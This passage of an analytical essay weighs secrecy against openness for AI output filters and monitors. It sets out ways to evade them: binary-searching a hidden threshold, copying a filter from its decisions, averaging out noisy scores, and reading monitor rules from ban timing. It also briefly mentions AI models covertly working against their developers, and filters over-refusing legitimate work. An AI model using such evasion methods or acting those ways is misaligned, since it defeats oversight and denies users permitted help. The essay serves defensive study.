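The 1975 paper also reports an opposing view, common among people used to military security. They accept that protection shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but would still keep the design secret because that makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. The two views are compatible, since an operator can build a filter to withstand disclosure and still choose not to publish every detail. Most of the paper's principles later entered the US Defense Department's standard for computer security, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*.

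### Why a key is easier to protect than a design

A key is small, which makes it easier to keep secret than a filter's design, which exists in documents, code and the memories of employees, some of whom will change jobs. The security researcher Steve Bellovin describes encryption as trading the insecurity of a communication line for that of a key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire.

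A leaked key is also quicker to replace than a leaked design, because the owner can pick a new key at random instead of having to invent a new design. What the attacker learned about the old key doesn't help with the new one.

The owner can also calculate how long it would take to guess a key. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. This may be enough against someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that makes a million guesses per second could try them all in less than half a second. With twelve letters, the same computer would need about 3,000 years.

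Such a margin can shrink, but experts can usually say by how much. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that roughly halves its bits of security. A scheme with 128 bits would have about 64 left, so breaking it would take around 2^64 operations instead of 2^128.

Saltzer and Schroeder warn that this kind of calculation isn't possible for many computer protections, because attackers get in by finding an error and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. This is also true of a classifier. If one expert needed 100 hours to find a jailbreak, another might need one hour or 500.

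Even an enormous number of possible keys may not protect a secret if an attacker learns something from every use. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of coded English are enough to leave essentially one solution, because English has so many regularities. Similarly, each filter decision an attacker sees can rule out some possibilities for how the filter works.

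### What could serve as a filter's key?

In Shannon's theory, an enemy who doesn't know which of several systems is in use treats the choice of system as part of the key. If three systems are equally likely, that choice adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty to the key. An attacker who thinks 1,000 filter designs are equally likely lacks about 10 bits, slightly more than a random two-letter password contains. The attacker may not even need those bits if the same jailbreak works on many of the designs.

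Parts of a filter other than the overall design might work better as a key. The next table compares four candidates.

| What the operator hides | How quickly can it change? | What happens to old jailbreaks after a change? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Slowly, by retraining | Some probably still work |
| The threshold | At once | Those that scored well below it still work |
| A hidden prompt or the policy's text | At once | Those that didn't depend on its wording still work |
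| A random choice among filters | At every request | Those that beat all the filters still work |

Changing the key in a good cipher makes everything the attacker knew about the old key useless, but none of these changes reliably does that.

The threshold is also easy to guess. Suppose a service returns scores between 0 and 1 but hides the threshold, and an attacker can write texts with roughly any score. The attacker tries a text that scores 0.5, learns which half contains the threshold, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries narrow it to a range about 0.001 wide. The weights are too numerous to guess, but anyone who can collect enough of a filter's decisions can generally train an approximate copy of it without seeing them. Hidden prompts offer uneven protection. MELON's hidden prompt, for example, still let 76% of attacks through when the attacker knew nothing about it.

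The random string in Data Sentinel looks most like a real key. A string of seven letters and digits has 62⁷, or about 3.5 trillion, possible values, and the defender can change it at any time. Nasr and colleagues beat the defence anyway, because their attacker didn't need to know the string. It only had to write text that left the detection model repeating the string. An enemy can't read a well-encrypted message without the key, but an attacker can get past a filter with just one harmful answer that the filter misjudges.

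*Gaming Security by Obscurity* proposes a more ambitious solution called one-way programming, which would make a program's logic very hard to recover. A secret design would then be more like a secret key, but operators cannot use this method today.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Supporters of open-source software argue that publishing a program lets more people find and fix its flaws. Companies that keep their code secret reply that attackers can read published code too. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) shows how these effects can cancel out.

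His model assumes that a program has many bugs and that testers try inputs at random. Bug i escapes detection for t hours with probability

e^(−Eᵢt)

where Eᵢ is larger for bugs that are easier to find. Testers tend to find the easy ones first, and the developer removes them. Over a long period of testing, the combined rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures comes to about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. If K is 1, then after 10,000 hours of testing, the next bug takes about 10,000 hours to find.

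If hiding the code makes every bug ten times harder to find, the developer's 10,000 hours of testing find only as many bugs as 1,000 hours would have with the code open, so more bugs remain. But attackers are also slowed tenfold, so they still need 10,000 hours to find one. This balance changes when the developer and the attackers have different access to the code.

| The developer tests with | The attacker searches with | Hours the attacker needs |
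|---|---|---|
| The code | The code | 10,000 |
| No code | No code | 10,000 |
| The code | No code | 100,000 |
| No code | The code | 1,000 |

The 100,000-hour case applies when an operator tests its filter with full access and attackers see only the filter's decisions. The 1,000-hour case could arise if an operator tested its filter only from outside and someone then stole the weights.

Anderson expects the developer's advantage to fade in commercial software, because outside testers soon do far more work than the developer's own staff. If outsiders add a million hours of testing, hiding the code from them raises the time an attacker needs only from 1.01 million hours to 1.1 million. A filter's operator may keep more of its advantage, since many people who find a jailbreak would rather use it than report it. A bounty programme gives them a reason to report it by paying them.

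Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, complains that some readers took his theorem to mean that open systems are never better. He intended it as a starting point. Since open and closed systems are equally secure in the ideal case, which one is more secure in practice depends on how the real system departs from that case.

One departure favours attackers when a system has many bugs that are each hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can use any of them, so finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 of the bugs and has a 99.9% chance of missing the one the attacker uses.

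In that situation, open review removes too few bugs to matter, while secrecy still slows the attacker down. The same may be true of a filter for meaning, because people can word a forbidden request in countless ways. But a filter's mistakes are often related, so a single report can help fix many of them at once, as the retraining experiment by Peng and colleagues showed. The more a filter's mistakes have in common, the more its operator gains from letting outsiders look for them.

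Another departure is that developers can be slow to fix the flaws people report. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. Companies like these can delay repairs while a flaw stays secret, so the prospect of publication puts pressure on them.

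### How often attackers come and what they learn

Military planners hide their defences, while programmers often say there is no security through obscurity. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, tries to explain why both can be right, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch a trespasser who comes once, but anyone who survives the fall can walk around it next time and tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers come rarely, learn little from each attempt and can't share what they learn.

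Computer attackers seldom face these limits. Suppose a program has twelve possible routes to a forbidden function, and eleven contain a trap that permanently disables that copy of the program. An attacker with only one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it on the first try, but an attacker with a dozen copies can try the routes in turn and will lose 5.5 copies on average before finding the one without a trap. Attackers can use accounts that an operator may ban in the same way.

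Swire developed the idea into a fuller model in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model classifies disclosures by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. This gives four cases, to which the table adds examples from filters.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | "Military": the rules of a hidden monitor | "Information sharing": a jailbreak that still works |
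| **Helps attackers little** | "Public domain": the fact that a service has a filter | "Open source": the methods for testing a filter |

A filter that anyone may query meets none of the conditions for successful hiding. An attacker can try it thousands of times, see whether each attempt passed, and post the successful ones online. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, a mailing-list message, Swire wrote that the number of attacks and communication among attackers strongly favour openness in networked systems. An operator can make secrecy more useful by banning accounts and checking identities, because each attacker then gets fewer attempts.

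In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) draws attention to L, the variable in Swire's model for how much an attacker learns from each attack. For example, L is higher when an attacker can see which of two layers blocked a prompt. Swire rates the variables only as high or low, so his model can't be used to quantify the difference. In a comment on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate, but named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

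In a chatbot service, a monitor that silently compares requests from many accounts can record an attack without revealing itself, whereas a classifier reveals itself when it blocks an answer. Hiding the monitor's rules should therefore help more than hiding the classifier's design. The experiment by Sabolić and colleagues suggests the same, since attackers could get around the monitor it tested by adapting to its published design.

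Attackers can learn about a hidden monitor by watching how the operator acts on its findings. If the service bans an account immediately after a request, the attacker can guess which request triggered the ban. Banning accounts in groups some days later reveals less, but gives attackers more time to use them.

Decoys also depend on secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a suggestion to build apparent flaws into a system and watch who tries to exploit them. An operator could do the same with a filter by letting a certain trick seem to work while releasing only harmless answers. Once attackers know which flaw is the decoy, they can avoid it.

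### Filters that change

Swire suggests that a defender could fill in some of the old pits and dig new ones between attacks, making even a perfect map from the previous attack useless. An operator could similarly pick a filter at random for each request or replace the filter often.

If a service checks each answer with one of five filters, chosen at random, a text that evades only one of them gets through on 20% of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the service closes the account after three blocks, the chance falls to 49%. If it runs all five filters on every answer and blocks any answer that one of them flags, this text never gets through. Random choice is therefore weaker than running all the filters, but it needs only a fifth of the computation if each filter uses the same amount.

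How much the operator gains by replacing a filter depends on how quickly attackers adapt. Suppose a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and stops working whenever the filter changes. If the operator changes the filter weekly, an attacker who works around the clock has a working jailbreak for 128 of every 168 hours, but if the operator changes it daily, the attacker never finds one in time.

This example assumes that every change defeats every old jailbreak, but a new classifier trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes. Frequent changes also leave less time for testing. Anthropic's final system of 2026 went through more than 1,700 hours of human attack, which would be impossible for a filter replaced daily. Kerckhoffs had a similar doubt about keys. He thought officers must be able to change them at will, but warned against counting on this in the confusion of a long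 campaign.

A defense needs some updating even when there is no secret to protect. *When Hackers Talk*, a mathematical model of a company defending itself against hackers, assumes that a detector gets worse at telling attacks from normal use as conditions change, and that the company must keep working to restore it. The model also includes hackers who respond to improvements in the detector.

### Making scores less useful

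An operator that returns scores could add random noise to them, which would slow an attack but not prevent it. An attacker can remove much of the noise by sending the same text repeatedly and averaging the results. Averaging n results shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker needs about 800 queries for each of two texts to distinguish a true score of 0.70 from one of 0.69 with reasonable confidence.

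Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose scores that are misleading instead of noisy. They work with image classifiers, which return a probability for each possible label. An attacker looks for small changes to a picture that reduce f, the gap between the two highest probabilities, until another label takes the lead. The defence returns altered probabilities, which give a false gap f̃. It chooses them to minimise

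⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

where ∇f is the direction in which the true gap rises fastest and ∇f̃ is the direction that the attacker infers. A negative value means that the two directions tend to point opposite ways. The defence always keeps the top label the same and limits the total change in the probabilities.

Suppose an attacker alters a few pixels and the true gap falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The service might report that it rose from 0.48 to 0.52, so the attacker discards a useful change. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the defence is deterministic and gives the same false answer each time. Javeri and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the success of four attacks on standard image tests without lowering the classifier's accuracy.

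The defence would do less for a language model's output filter. It hides how close an input is to changing the label, but it leaves the label visible, and a filter's label is its decision to pass or block. Davies and colleagues got past commercial classifiers using only those decisions. An operator can also withhold scores completely unless honest customers need them, and under this defence those customers would get altered scores.

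### When a hidden rule misleads honest people

Secrecy can also increase a classifier's mistakes by confusing people the owner wants to accept. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change something about themselves to get a better result, such as loan applicants who try to raise their credit scores. If the rule is secret, the applicants have to guess it from what they know about other people's results.

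Suppose a bank has 100 applicants, and those with a natural score of at least 60 will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, and will if they expect it to get them the loan. The bank therefore sets the threshold at 70.

| Natural score | Applicants | Should get the loan? | Threshold published | Threshold hidden, applicants guess 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 40 | No | Refused | Refused |
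| 60 to 64 | 10 | Yes | Raise their score to 70 and get it | Raise their score to 65 and are refused |
| 65 to 69 | 10 | Yes | Raise their score to 70 and get it | Do nothing and are refused |
| 70 or above | 40 | Yes | Get it | Get it |

The bank makes no mistakes when it publishes the threshold, but refuses 20 people who would have repaid when it keeps the threshold hidden. It also makes mistakes if applicants guess too high. If they think the threshold is 75, those with 60 to 64 points can't reach it and don't try, so the bank wrongly refuses ten people.

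Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in errors the price of opacity. Let e be the share of people the bank misjudges under a published rule, and let d be the share whose result changes when the bank hides the rule. At most e of the changed results can correct old mistakes, and the rest are new mistakes. The error rate therefore rises by at least d − 2e, so the price of opacity must be positive when d is greater than 2e. In the example, d is 20% and e is zero, so errors rise by 20 percentage points.

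The bank loses when qualified applicants guess wrongly, but a chatbot operator benefits when an attacker does. If the 20 applicants with 60 to 69 points had been fraudsters, hiding the threshold would have prevented 20 errors instead of causing them. The applicants also get only one chance, while an attacker can correct a wrong guess with the next prompt.

The result is more relevant to a chatbot's honest users. A chemist who doesn't know what the policy permits may give up on a legitimate question or word it in a way that triggers the filter. Publishing the policy would help that chemist, but it can also help attackers. In Uber's tests, the policy's text was the most useful thing an attacker could have.

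## What do developers disclose about their safeguards, and who can test them?

Developers publish some facts about their filters and show others only to selected testers. Anthropic has published more than OpenAI or Google about how its output filters work, but none of the three publishes enough for an outsider to check every claim it makes.

### What the companies publish

In their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues print their full rules for chemical weapons and the prompt templates for both classifiers. They also disclose that they trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, so an attacker who reads the paper knows that this obvious approach will probably attract attention. In a footnote, they say they omitted certain details "to preserve system security", but they don't name them, so readers can't tell whether the details are minor settings or affect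 the results.

When Anthropic described the replacement system in 2026, it published the probe's training formula and named the two kinds of attack that had beaten the original. By then it had built a system meant to stop both. It also acknowledged that attackers can probably find new jailbreaks that weaken the model's answers less than known ones do.

Anthropic's 2025 tests with human attackers used a prototype, while its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 covers a model that customers use. But Anthropic describes the safeguards there as modelled on the 2026 research design, so readers can't be sure which details of the research paper still apply.

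OpenAI says more about which kinds of safeguard it uses than about how each one works. In its GPT-5.6 announcement, it lists training to refuse, real-time checks during generation, signals from accounts, different levels of access, monitoring, enforcement and continued testing. It says the exact configuration varies between models.

OpenAI's safeguards and its reporting on them vary between models, which makes its claims harder to check. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) covered one model and described its safeguards largely by comparison with earlier ones. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covered three models, all of which OpenAI treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Each model has safeguards adapted to its abilities, so a test of one model's filter may not apply to the other two. The later card for GPT-6 Astra excludes the classifiers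 from its jailbreak tests.

Google returns scores to its customers, so they can measure how a filter behaves on their own questions. But outsiders can't examine how Google's detector, Model Armor, works, because the company hasn't published the design.

Google and OpenAI have also released filters that anyone can download, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Researchers can test these as often as they like, without a company's permission. The results don't necessarily apply to the filters on the companies' own services.

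### Bug bounties and private reports

A bug bounty lets a company tell testers more than it tells the public. Anthropic, for example, told its participants about the system's architecture and tied their payment to how many forbidden questions they got answered. This gave participants a reason to look for harmful answers the filter missed, but not to report harmless questions it blocked. A bounty of this kind would not have revealed how much ordinary traffic the 2025 prototype refused.

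Companies usually ask people who find a flaw to report it privately and wait before publishing. This practice comes from ordinary software security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed gives attackers a working method. OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, require participants to keep details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. The team aims to authorise release within 90 days of receiving a report. Participants may not make threats or attach conditions to their reports.

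In its policy on security flaws, OpenAI says it will try to acknowledge a report within three business days. It asks people not to publicise details while it works on a repair, and says it will keep the report confidential too. OpenAI directs people with AI safety issues to separate channels, so the policy's terms may not apply to someone who has found a jailbreak.

OpenAI also keeps control over when to disclose flaws it finds in other companies' software, and its policy commits to no strict timetable. The policy allows publication if the software's owner agrees or if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI may tell government security agencies without the owner's consent.

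Delaying publication of a jailbreak protects users only if the company uses the time to repair the flaw. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently finds the same jailbreak, the chance that at least one does within 90 days is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If the company repairs the filter in a week, the chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak before the repair is about 7%. Publishing on the first day would give the jailbreak to every attacker at once, so a short delay is better than none, but secrecy protects users less the longer the flaw stays open.

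Disclosing a flaw safely is harder for filters than for ordinary software, because a repair may stop the reported prompt but not its variants. Publishing the prompt after such a repair could still help attackers. The tester might instead publish the success rate and the general type of attack, and give the exact prompts only to the company and to other testers who can check the repair.

### Government testers

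Government institutes can test filters without depending on a company's bounty payments. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, details of its safeguards' design and known weaknesses, along with live classifier scores. A public attacker would have much less information, so it is stronger evidence for the safeguards if these testers find no attack than if less informed testers find none. However, an attack they do find may be less useful to an ordinary attacker, who can't see the scores. This is less of a concern for the automated attack by Davies and colleagues at the UK institute, which needed only the decisions to pass or block.

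Unlike a bounty participant, a government may also influence whether a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch in June. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, and told the government who they were.

### Evaluators inside the companies

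In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

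The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

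METR (2026) had more restrictive terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year, in June. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR received the finished model, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Comparing the two versions can help a tester separate the safeguards' effects from the model's own behavior.

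OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks of access to a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve those staff. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

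Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not to remove anything simply because a finding is unfavourable.

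Another of Apollo's terms restricts when it can publish what OpenAI employees say. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
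|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
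| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some statements by employees |

The right to describe redactions matters because readers can't otherwise know whether a company removed the worst evidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information in August 2026 that it could have kept private, but only on the assumption that it isn't silently omitting something worse. An evaluator who has seen the private version can test that assumption. METR did so in March for an earlier document, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on the unredacted text, describes what the public version left out.

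Evaluators can also disagree with the company in public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

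Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to its limited access. Mowshowitz points out that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

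For output filters, a bigger limitation is that none of the assessments checks how well the filter on a public chatbot withstands a user who wants dangerous instructions. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will review tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine a training run, and may test a monitor for misbehaving models. The METR review published in November was about the automation of AI research. So far, the evaluators with the deepest access have published little about whether output filters work.

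Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying too much on private verdicts about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to trust judgements they can't examine. The problem is smaller for filters, because a company can state how many people attacked one, for how long, what information they had and how many times they succeeded. Publishing those figures gives an attacker little help.

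### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to test their safeguards. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

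A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. In a footnote to its 2025 paper, Anthropic gave a reason for its omissions but said almost nothing about what kind of information it left out. The law doesn't apply to research papers, so Anthropic had no duty to say more there.

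The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on risks and safeguards. They must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything whose disclosure would make their safeguards less effective.

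The Code gives outside testers more protection than the Californian law does. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and private reporting. A company may delay publication by at most 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. In the earlier example, an attacker has about a 34% chance of independently finding the jailbreak within six weeks, compared with 60% over the 90 days that OpenAI's bounty programme aims for.

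Neither text requires a company to publish its filter's threshold or complete rules. Both focus on large-scale harm, so they also don't require the company to disclose how often the filter blocks harmless questions.

### Who can challenge a filter's mistakes?

Evaluators may help improve a filter, but they don't help a chemist whose legitimate question it has blocked. Amer and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a filter should say who can question and repair it. Those people need enough information and time to examine its decisions, and the authority to overturn them, change the policy or suspend the system. Human approval is not enough if the approver can't do these things.

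Amer and colleagues also reject the idea that blocking more is always safer. A blocked answer may contain a warning, a remedy or evidence that the policy is wrong. For example, a filter on chemical weapons might refuse to tell a cleaner which two products release a toxic gas when mixed. The researchers therefore want a policy to state what error rate it tolerates and who reviews the cases it gets wrong.

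Current arrangements only partly meet these demands. Embedded evaluators have information, and their terms let them publish, but they have no power to change a filter. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least see what the public version omits. Users have the least information and no authority. Anthropic tells the programmer which category of its policy led to a block, but the category alone doesn't show which rule the question broke or how to get a mistake corrected.

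Companies do loosen filters that block too much, as Anthropic did when it reduced Fable 5's biology blocks, but they decide when and how far. If they regularly published false-refusal rates by field, biologists and security engineers could see whether false refusals fell mostly on them. Attackers would gain little from these figures, because an average rate doesn't identify a prompt that gets past the filter.

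Publishing the full text of a policy is harder to justify, because it would help attackers as well as honest users. A company could publish the categories with examples of what is allowed and what is prohibited, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons and cybersecurity, and let independent reviewers see the rest. Those reviewers could then judge disputed refusals against the complete rules.

An appeals process would need limits, because attackers could appeal against correct refusals to find out why the filter had blocked them, and they would learn more from a detailed explanation than from the refusal alone. To make this harder, the operator could accept appeals only from accounts with a verified identity, but that would exclude honest users who want to stay anonymous. The operator could instead correct mistakes without explaining which part of the rule had applied, but then people whose appeals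 failed would not get a reason they could dispute.
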